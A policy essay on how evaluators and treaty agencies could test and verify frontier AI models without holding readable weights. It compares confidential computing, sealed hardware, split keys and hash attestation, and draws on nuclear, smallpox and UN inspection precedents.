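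In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and see versions the company uses internally but never sells. The developer would keep the weights, and the evaluator would not need permission to copy them. Whether embedded evaluators could do white-box tests would depend on the tools and permissions each company gave them.

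Embedding evaluators in a company also creates new insiders. By Nevo's illustrative figures, adding five evaluators to a group of ten people who can read the weights would raise the chance of a leak from about 18% to about 26%. The company can avoid most of this increase by giving evaluators an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights.

Testers' independence is harder to protect when they work at the developer's site. Brundage and colleagues think a secure testing environment should stop the developer from watching or influencing the tests, partly so that it cannot train its next model to pass them. That is difficult when the developer owns the building, the computers and the network. An evaluator who spends months with the same team might also become reluctant to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, in either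 direction, and disclosure of financial ties.

Testing on site takes a lot of expert time. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit lasting a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Continuous access with specialised technical checks could cost several million dollars a year. A company with a leading model could afford this more easily than CAISI, but if the company pays, the evaluator has another reason to please it.

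### Confidential computing

Confidential computing could let a verifier host a model whose weights it can't read. A test would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer sends the encrypted weights to a host, which could be the verifier, a cloud company or the developer's own data centre.
2. The host starts a protected area of the machine, called an enclave, with software that both sides have approved.
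3. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave is running.
4. The developer checks the attestation and sends the decryption key to the enclave through an encrypted connection.
5. The tester checks the same attestation and sends encrypted questions. The enclave returns only the outputs that the approved software permits.

Testing a model inside an enclave can keep the weights from the tester and the test questions from the developer. White-box testing is possible if the approved software includes the right tools, but each new tool needs approval, which slows exploratory work. The software also needs a cap on outputs, because an enclave that returned all the internal data a tester requested could leak the model through its normal outputs.

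Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tested such evaluations with AISI and Anthropic on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools must become more efficient before developers can use them reliably on large computations.

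In the interviews and workshop for *AI Security Priorities*, leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among possible security projects. They treated it as something developers still need to put in place, which fits with the pilots. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, also helped Anthropic write its design principles for confidential computing, so it may have a commercial interest in the idea.

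In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated attacks on the confidential-computing features of widely used server processors. They placed inexpensive devices between a processor and its memory to observe or interfere with the encrypted data passing between them. Some of the attacks exposed the keys that processors use to sign attestations. An attacker with one of those keys can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave.

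These attacks required physical access, which chip makers generally exclude from their security claims for commercial products. That may be reasonable for a cloud customer who mainly fears remote hackers, but not for a developer that sends its weights to a government. The government owns the building, employs the technicians and can take a server to a laboratory. If it recovered a signing key, it could send the developer a forged attestation and receive the decryption key in return. It would then have a working copy of the model, and the test would still look normal to the developer.

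A developer that sends encrypted weights to a state's own data centre still relies on that state's good faith, because encryption can't stop the state from taking the model. Encryption would still help against remote hackers, and against an administrator who can log in but can't tamper with the machines unobserved, which makes it useful to a friendly institute worried about rival states.

If the developer hosts the machine, the weights stay where they were, but the developer could use the same kind of attack to read the tester's secret questions or disguise which model is running. A cloud company could host the test instead, with the developer and tester both monitoring it. Both would have to trust the company and consider whether the country where it operates could force it to cooperate.

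### Sealed hardware

With sealed hardware, the verifier would keep the model in a locked unit that it cannot open. The developer would load the weights, seal the unit and deliver it. Sensors inside would erase the decryption key if anyone drilled into the case, tried to open it or cut the power in a suspicious way. Banks already use small devices of this kind to protect encryption keys.

A frontier model needs a much larger unit. A 1-terabyte model would require at least six AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, along with power and cooling. Every cable and cooling pipe would have to pass through the protective case. Technicians could not open the unit to replace a failed chip without erasing the key, and the developer would then have to send a new unit or install the model again.

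*AI Security Priorities* ranks a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance and says engineers still have to design and build it. The module could protect against the physical attacks that defeat ordinary confidential computing, but a state would have plenty of time to study a unit in its own laboratory, and the sensors would have to work against methods the designer had never seen. A developer could reduce the risk by lending the unit for only a few weeks and inspecting it afterwards, although the inspection could reveal a theft only after it had happened.

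The verifier would also have to trust the developer not to load a different model, or software that changed the model's answers during a test. Independent engineers could inspect the design before the units were sealed, and the verifier could pick a unit at random from a batch and take it apart. Brundage and colleagues include similar destructive testing of hardware samples in their most demanding level of audit.

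### Split keys

A verifier could store an encrypted model without being able to decrypt it alone if the developer split the key. In the simplest version, the developer chooses a random number and gives it to the verifier, then subtracts it from the key and keeps the result. Each part looks random on its own, but adding the two parts together produces the key.

A thief who stole the encrypted file and the verifier's part of the key would still need the developer's part. Anyone able to steal that could probably steal the developer's own copy of the weights, so the stored file would add very little risk. But a developer under investigation could refuse to provide its part. To prevent this, the key could be split into three parts, any two of which are enough, with the third held by a court or another neutral body. The verifier and that body could then decrypt the file without the developer. If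 each had an independent 5% yearly chance of losing its part to a thief, the chance of both losing theirs in the same year would be 0.25%, compared with 5% for an ordinary copy.

Splitting keys is an established technique, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend one form of it, threshold cryptography, at the third of their five security levels for protecting training techniques. It protects a stored model much better than a running one, because the holders must combine their parts of the key before anyone can run the weights in the normal way. If they do this on an ordinary server, its administrator may be able to copy the model. An enclave would still leave the model exposed to weaknesses in the enclave's hardware. Some cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays split or encrypted throughout, but they are far too slow for testing a frontier model.

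Split keys are most useful to a testing institute for keeping evidence. The institute could preserve the exact version it tested, in case of a later accident or dispute, without holding a readable copy in the meantime. Rival states could divide a key in the same way, though they might find it harder to agree on a neutral holder.

### Checking which model is running

All of these arrangements can fail if the tester examines one model and the public gets another. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may change a model significantly during a 20-day evaluation, so that the version it releases is too different from the one testers saw. A dishonest developer could also deliberately give testers a more cautious version.

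A cryptographic hash can show whether two files are identical. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. The developer could give the tester the hash of the weights before the test. If someone later produced the file that the developer released, the tester could hash it and compare the two hashes without having stored the model.

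A hash identifies a file but doesn't show which file a server is running. For that, the tester needs an attestation from the server's hardware that includes the hash. The tester first sends a random number, which the hardware must include in its signed reply so that the developer can't reuse an old reply. After release, the tester makes the same request to the public servers and checks that the hashes match. The tester should choose these servers at random, because a developer could otherwise keep a few approved machines for inspections and run another model on the rest.

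Even an honest developer would sometimes fail this check. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to serve, which changes every hash even if the model behaves almost identically. The tester could ask for hashes of both versions and run a smaller set of tests on the compressed one. If the developer removes a model's trained refusals for testing, its hash will also differ from the public model's. The tester can't use hashes to prove that these two models are otherwise the same, so it would need the developer's records of how one was made from the other.

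Besides the weights, the instructions given to the model, the classifiers around it and the tools it can use all affect what the product does. An attestation that covered only the weights would not reveal a change to any of these, so the developer would need to include the full set of software and settings, and issue new hashes whenever it updated them.

A simpler check is to send the same questions to the tested and public versions and compare the answers, or the output probabilities if the developer provides them. Hurel and colleagues list this behavioural fingerprinting as a way for attackers to learn about a model, but testers can use it too. It needs no special hardware and could reveal the substitution of a very different model, but it might miss a rare hidden behaviour that the questions didn't trigger.

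Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors would confirm that the tested model is the deployed one. They reserve hardware attestation for the fourth level, which they consider infeasible today and possible in late 2027 at the earliest, even with early investment. Until then, testers will mostly have to rely on company records, developer-reported hashes and comparisons of behaviour. These methods are good at catching mistakes but weaker against deliberate deception.

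### Design secrets

Testers who never receive the weights may still learn how the developer made them. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned that some valuable techniques can leak through a brief conversation, a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen. A data cap of 1 gigabyte a day would not prevent this, because a tester can simply remember a useful idea.

These secrets can be worth more than a single model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that, from 2012 to 2023, better techniques halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. A rival could apply a stolen technique to several generations of its own models, whereas a stolen copy of the weights soon falls behind. But the rival would need chips, data and engineers to use the technique, so design secrets are more useful to a competing company or a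 major state than to a criminal group.

Giving an institute a copy of the weights can expose design secrets, because the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to build the model. But an evaluator embedded at the company may learn more about its methods, since the evaluator meets researchers and sees their unfinished work. Testing at the developer's site instead of the institute's can therefore lower the risk to the weights while increasing the risk to design secrets.

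The risk grows when one organisation tests several companies' models. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators could carry knowledge from one developer to another without meaning to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly note that former employees may not realise that something they know is a secret. Outsiders could also get information from a tester by asking friendly questions at a conference.

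The usual remedy is to divide the work. One tester could examine a model's behaviour while another reviewed its training data, and neither would need to know the full method. At the highest level of security that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, nobody works across the most sensitive areas. Such a rule would protect secrets well if applied to testers, but it could prevent the same expert from comparing two companies' safeguards or noticing a danger that several parts of a system create together. Most tests of a model's capabilities don't require detailed knowledge of how the developer trained it, so testers could often avoid the problem by asking for less information.

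### Tests that still need custody

Testers don't seem to need a readable copy of a model for any of the usual tests of its abilities or safeguards. They can ask it questions, fine-tune it and examine its internals on the developer's machines, if the developer provides the tools. Holding a copy can be faster and more convenient, especially for white-box researchers who keep changing their methods, but on-site access would give them much of the same freedom.

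The clearest exception is a test that the government has to keep secret from the developer, such as one that uses classified questions about nuclear weapons. Confidential computing may eventually allow such a test to run on the developer's machines, but with current hardware, a government could reasonably worry that the developer could open a machine and read the questions. It would probably insist on a classified facility, though a cleared cloud company, rather than the testing institute, could hold the weights there.

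The answer is less clear when a developer is suspected of cheating. A verifier with its own copy could test it without the developer interfering, but the developer might have handed over the wrong file, so the verifier would still have to compare the copy with the model on the public servers. A surprise inspection of those servers might reveal more than holding a copy would.

Testers may also want to repeat an evaluation after the developer has withdrawn or changed a model. Charnock and colleagues consider stable access to the same version important for checking earlier results. The developer could archive that version on its own servers, or the verifier could store an encrypted copy with a split key. In either case, the verifier would not have a readable copy while nobody needed to run the model.

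## Could a treaty agency guard weights that its own members want?

A treaty agency probably could not protect readable copies of frontier models from its strongest members. RAND reserves OC5, its top class of attack, for the most capable states, and an agreement on AI would achieve little without those states as members. These same states would help fund the agency, lend it staff and perhaps host its buildings. The main published designs largely avoid the problem by leaving the weights with their developers and giving the agency chip records, hashes and test results.

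### Members with a motive to steal

A national testing institute can ask its government to vet its staff and watch for foreign spies. A treaty agency would have to rely on its member governments for this, and they would include those most likely to steal the weights.

The agency's first difficulty would be getting security clearances for its staff. An American clearance means the US government trusts someone to keep American secrets. It would not reassure China, and neither government would show the other its files on an applicant. The agency could check references and finances itself, but it would have no intelligence service to warn it that a candidate had been meeting foreign agents.

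Members could instead have the right to reject candidates. Under nuclear safeguards agreements, the IAEA needs a state's consent to each inspector it sends there. An agency that held models from five states would probably need all five to approve each person with access. If each state independently rejected 30% of candidates, only 17% would pass. But a candidate who secretly worked for one of the five could still pass, since that state would approve its own agent.

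Governments often lend staff to international bodies, and those employees may depend on their governments for their next job. During the Cold War, both superpowers had agents on the UN's staff at the same time. In 1978 an American court convicted two Soviet employees of the UN Secretariat of espionage. The same year Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat and UN under-secretary-general, defected to the United States after passing information to the CIA.

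Unlike a national institute, a treaty agency could pair staff from rival states whenever someone handled the weights. An American and a Chinese administrator are less likely to plan a theft together than two colleagues from the same country. But a person's nationality doesn't always show whom they work for. Suppose one in 20 members of a large staff secretly worked for the same state. If pairs were chosen at random, both members would be its agents in about one of every 400 shifts, or almost three times a year at three shifts a day. A small staff with carefully chosen pairs would be safer.

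Immunity would make a theft harder to investigate. International officials usually cannot be prosecuted for their official acts, and the host's police may not enter an agency's premises without permission. These rules protect inspectors from a host that wants to intimidate them. Stealing a model is not an official act, and the head of the agency could waive a suspect's immunity. But the host could not arrest a suspect who had already gone home if the home state had ordered the theft. Members' diplomats could also carry a portable drive holding a 2.4-terabyte model in a diplomatic bag, which the host normally may not open.

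No location solves these problems. A host controls the electricity, the data cables, the roads and many of the contractors, and a powerful host could seize the weights if it was willing to break the agreement openly. A small neutral country would have less use for the models but would also be less able to detect a major power's operation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from Oxford, includes a neutral data centre among the options. It treats the data centre's location and the choice of institution to oversee verification as political decisions with drawbacks either way.

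A government can threaten to retaliate against a state that steals from its companies. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft and sabotage first in importance. A treaty agency could not make such threats itself. Its members could, but before retaliating they would have to establish which of them had taken the weights, which would be hard because several would have had staff in the agency's building.

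### What the agency would have to check

Whether an agency needs weights depends on the rule it enforces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, describes how states could check compliance with many kinds of rules. The rules in the table follow the paper's examples, and the last column is a judgement based on the checks it describes.

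| Rule | What the agency must establish | Need for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| No member may own more than a set number of AI chips | How many chips exist and who owns them | None |
| Nobody may train a model above a set size | What large groups of chips have computed | A jointly guarded machine may have to read them briefly |
| Every frontier model must pass a safety test before wide release | The result, and that the tested model is the released one | Brief use during the test |
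| A member must share access to a particular model | That foreign users' answers come from that model | Brief use to reproduce a sample of answers |

None of these rules requires the agency to keep a readable copy. The strongest reason to keep one is that the agency could continue testing if a government refused to cooperate after an accident or an accusation. But Baker and colleagues point out that, as in nuclear agreements, other states could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. The agency could also leave a copy with the developer under a split key.

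### Where the main proposals would keep the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out in detail how a verifier could detect a forbidden training run without seeing the model. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into an AI chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory to the developer's own storage. It also computes a hash of that part.
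2. The hash stays on the chip, or the chip sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. The developer keeps a record of the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model, and gives the verifier hashes of these.
4. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, look for tampering and collect the hashes.
5. The developer loads the original files onto a "trusted cluster", a group of machines with no outside connection or permanent storage. The cluster compares the files with the hashes, repeats short stretches of the training and reports whether the developer passed.

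The verifier keeps the hashes and the verdict, and the developer keeps the weights.

Random inspection works because a large training run uses many chips. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's chips and each had saved a hash, inspectors who checked 230 chips at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would have the same chance of detecting a run of roughly 10^25 calculations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. The estimate is based on ten million chips worldwide and 1,000 inspections per inspector each year. The IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

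This scheme creates a security risk for the developer, which must store many intermediate versions of the model until the verifier has checked them. Each could take up terabytes, and a version from late in training might be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model. Shavit also left open the important problem of telling a true training record from a skilful forgery. Nobody had a proven way to do this, and researchers had already fooled earlier methods.

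Baker and colleagues develop the trusted cluster further by dividing control of it. The verifier supplies and operates the machines, so it can trust the results. The developer's side controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals and checks that nobody leaves with an unauthorised storage device. The model's owner therefore remains responsible for keeping the weights in, so the agency doesn't have to be good at guarding them. A bribed employee could still help a thief, but Baker and colleagues note that developers already accept that risk in their own data centres.

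They would also limit what each test reveals, ideally to a yes or no. A thief who extracted one bit per test would need about 19 trillion tests to copy a 2.4-terabyte model. Larger outputs would be more informative but riskier, since even a few kilobytes might reveal a valuable algorithm. If a result was ambiguous, the two sides could agree to longer outputs and, as a last resort, let the verifier read the developer's code. But this would give a state that wanted another's secrets a reason to keep calling results ambiguous.

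Harack and colleagues reach a similar design from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that states will use AI for secret military and intelligence work and that a treaty may have to cover it. They propose special-purpose monitoring devices in ordinary data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where tests could run without exposing private information. They think states could verify compliance with rules on data centres this way after about five years of serious effort, but not today. They observe that when one state gives another sensitive technology, the main obstacle is showing that the recipient won't use it against the giver. Anyone depositing weights with an agency would need the same assurance about every member with staff there.

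The most restrictive of these proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations. Members would move any group of more than 16 leading AI chips, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. The agreement's main components are an executive council, controls on chips, limits on research, and enforcement. They do not include a store of weights.

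But inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips, including some running existing models. An inspector who tampered with the machines might be able to steal weights that the agency never held. Moving chips to fewer sites could also concentrate the models there. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but they accept this risk because they consider an unrestricted AI race more dangerous.

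Work from 2026 mostly continues in the same direction. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board also discusses ways to verify claims about frontier models without undermining confidentiality. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an arrangement modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, whose member states adopt common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance. This arrangement would not need a formal treaty or a central store of models.

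Gomes describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for a more conventional agency, an International Artificial Intelligence Agency convened by the UN. The United States and China would begin negotiations immediately and establish the agency by 2028. Gomes warns that diplomacy moves more slowly than AI and that the industry could gain too much influence over such a body.

### Urenco and its subcontractor

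In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop centrifuges together for enriching uranium, which can be used in power stations or, if enriched further, in bombs. Their company, Urenco, held secrets that many states wanted. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that subcontracted for Urenco's Dutch partner.

FDO sent Khan to the enrichment plant at Almelo, where in 1974 he spent more than two weeks translating German designs for an advanced centrifuge. A colleague, the photographer Frits Veerman, became suspicious and reported him. In 1975 the firm moved Khan to less sensitive work, and that December he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers. Pakistan used the technology to make nuclear weapons, and Khan's network later sold it to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

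The Dutch security service had been watching Khan. Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that it could learn more about his activities. If Lubbers was right, an ally of Urenco's owners put its own intelligence gathering ahead of protecting their secret. A treaty agency that relied on its members to catch spies would be exposed to similar decisions.

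The Urenco case shows that three friendly governments could protect a joint secret only as well as their least careful contractor did. It is not an example of a member stealing from a shared institution, because Pakistan was not one of Urenco's owners. The danger to weights is also greater than the case suggests. Khan stole centrifuge designs, and Pakistan needed years of engineering and many foreign parts to use them, whereas someone who steals a finished model needs only suitable hardware.

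Urenco's owners later found a safer way to share the technology. Plants in France and the United States now use its centrifuges under "black box" terms, which let them operate the machines without learning how to make them. In much the same way, sealed hardware would let an agency's members use a model without getting access to its weights.

### The Iraq inspections

The UN set up a special commission, UNSCOM, in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it borrowed inspectors, surveillance flights and listening equipment from governments. Inspectors began intercepting Iraqi officials' communications to find out how Iraq was hiding parts of its programmes.

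In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that for three years US intelligence had placed agents and equipment in UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the commission's knowledge. Some of the equipment was hidden in the system that sent pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, also accused the United States of taking over UNSCOM's own eavesdropping for its own purposes. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and none returned until late 2002. The inspectorate that replaced UNSCOM hired its staff as UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments.

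This is the closest precedent for a member misusing a verifier, though the target, Iraq, was a defeated country that could do little to resist. The United States or China would be much better able to examine or refuse monitoring equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that someone could misuse verification tools, and Baker and colleagues suggest precautions that would have helped in Iraq. All sides would use the same simple, published design for each device, watch the devices being made, scan them for anything added and take apart a random sample.

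Baker and colleagues also recommend leaving spying to national agencies. States already face spying from one another, and an international agency that could spy would add a new threat. National agencies have more experience too, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. However, an agency that depends on members' intelligence has to judge whether a tip is true and why the member offered it.

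### The smallpox repositories

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but dozens of laboratories had kept samples of the virus. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, had died after catching smallpox, probably from a laboratory in her building. Under pressure from the WHO, laboratories destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two authorised repositories. The repositories are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at the Vector institute in Siberia, which took over from a Moscow institute in 1994.

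The WHO inspects both smallpox repositories and oversees research on the virus, but the United States and Russia keep the samples. The arrangement limited custody to two states without creating an international repository. Neither state gained dangerous material it had lacked, and neither had to trust the WHO to guard its samples from the other. No theft from either repository is publicly known.

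Inspecting the declared samples did not reveal everything, though. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said the Soviet Union had produced tonnes of smallpox for weapons while it hosted one of the official repositories. In 2014 US government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington, some still containing live virus.

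A virus resembles model weights more closely than uranium does, because anyone with a small sample can grow more, just as anyone with the weights can copy them. In both cases, an inspector can confirm that a declared stock is secure but cannot prove that no other stock exists. Guarding authorised stocks also becomes less effective as other ways to obtain the same thing appear. In 2018 Canadian researchers described rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they had bought commercially. Open-weight models similarly reduce the benefit of guarding an older closed model.

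The comparison with smallpox is weaker for models in daily use. Few people need the live virus, so two locked laboratories are enough. A successful AI company may run copies of a model on thousands of servers, and an agreement that confined the model to two sites would stop most of that business.

### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when a country promises to dismantle warheads. They need to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead and not a decoy, but the warhead's design is secret. A detector that measured the radiation in enough detail to confirm this could also reveal the design.

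One solution is an information barrier, a device that processes the measurements internally and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment between 1996 and 2002. The host fears that the device will secretly record the measurements, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged the light, so both need to examine the device thoroughly.

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. The inspector first needs a warhead that both sides accept as real, for example one chosen at random from a deployed missile. The test then compares other objects with it:

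1. The host secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If a real warhead would let 400 neutrons reach a detector and the agreed total is 1,000, the host starts it at 600.
2. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors to use on the accepted warhead and which to use on the object under test.
3. A machine fires neutrons through both.
4. The inspector reads the totals. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, which reveals nothing about the design. A decoy produces different totals in some places.

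A host could load one set of detectors to suit a decoy, but would be caught if the inspector used that set on the real warhead. With two sets, a cheating host would have a 50% chance of going undetected in each test and about a 3% chance of going undetected through five. Researchers demonstrated the method on arrangements of metal cubes in 2016, but it has not yet been demonstrated on warheads.

Trusted clusters borrow the idea of the information barrier. Showing that two objects match is hard for warheads but easy for weights, because identical files have the same hash. It is harder to determine what a model can do, and there is no accepted reference model for which a match would show that a model is safe.

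*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that deleting a file of model weights doesn't show whether other copies exist, whereas dismantling a warhead leaves one fewer. Weights have none of the physical limits that apply to uranium and plutonium.

A warhead also sits passively during its test, while a model has to run on complicated chips, which makes the barrier much harder to trust. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential-computing and related security technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD. Nuclear safeguards may therefore be more useful as a source of individual methods than as a complete template for AI. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) takes that approach, examining the IAEA's tools one by one.

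### A vault, joint seals or records only

An agency could keep the weights in a central vault, leave them in their home countries under joint seals, or hold only hashes and records. The table compares what a dishonest member could take or hide under each arrangement.

| Design | What a member could steal through the agency | Cheating the agency would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Central vault | Working copies of every deposited model | Models that a member never deposits; weaker versions deposited in place of the real ones; copies used elsewhere |
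| Weights at home under joint seals | Little, unless its inspectors could break into another member's sealed unit | Copies made before sealing; secret models; use of unsealed copies |
| Hashes and records | Details of chips and training runs | Hidden chips; small training runs; forged records; stolen weights |

A central vault would make testing easiest, since the agency could examine any deposited model at any time, but it would also be the most attractive target. If four rival members each had an independent 5% yearly chance of stealing from it, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 19% a year. A member that left the agreement would want its models back, but it could never be sure that the agency and the other members had kept no copies.

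The vault would be a poor way to catch cheating. A government could deposit the model its companies sell and keep a more capable one for its own use. Testers could compare the deposited model with the public version, but that would not reveal a secret one.

Joint seals would add much less risk of theft. The weights would stay in a country that already had them, inside a sealed unit or as an encrypted file whose key several parties share. Inspectors from rival states could each fit their own seal and return to check it, so they would notice if the owner opened the unit. A state could still break the seals openly and leave the agreement, but it would take only its own model. North Korea broke with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in a similar way, removing IAEA seals in December 2002 and announcing its withdrawal the next month.

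Seals work best on a model that nobody is meant to use, or on a reference copy kept as evidence. They would do little to control a model that its developer also runs on thousands of ordinary servers, because sealing one copy doesn't affect the others.

Hashes and records would expose the least. A thief can't turn a hash back into a model. The records would still need protection, because a list of chip locations and training dates would help an intelligence service decide which data centre to attack. It might also reveal that a member was training an unusually large model.

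An agency that held only records could miss much cheating. Shavit's scheme would not cover older chips without the right security features, chips exempt from monitoring, or small training runs. A developer could also fine-tune a permitted model for a forbidden purpose with relatively little computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) observes that earlier work has not established how far the computing power needed for a violation can fall before verification and enforcement become infeasible.

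Better algorithms make this problem worse each year because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer chips. Baker and colleagues therefore combine technical checks with interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence. These human sources work best when many people know about a project, as with GPT-4, for which OpenAI listed 287 contributors. If AI systems take over more of the research, a government could cheat with far fewer people.

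None of the three designs would reliably reveal a stolen copy in use. Shavit notes that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably, and that running a model takes far less specialised hardware than training it. The MIRI proposal would allow groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At 80 gigabytes each, 16 of these chips have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a 1-terabyte model. A member that stole such a model could therefore run it on a small scale without exceeding that limit.
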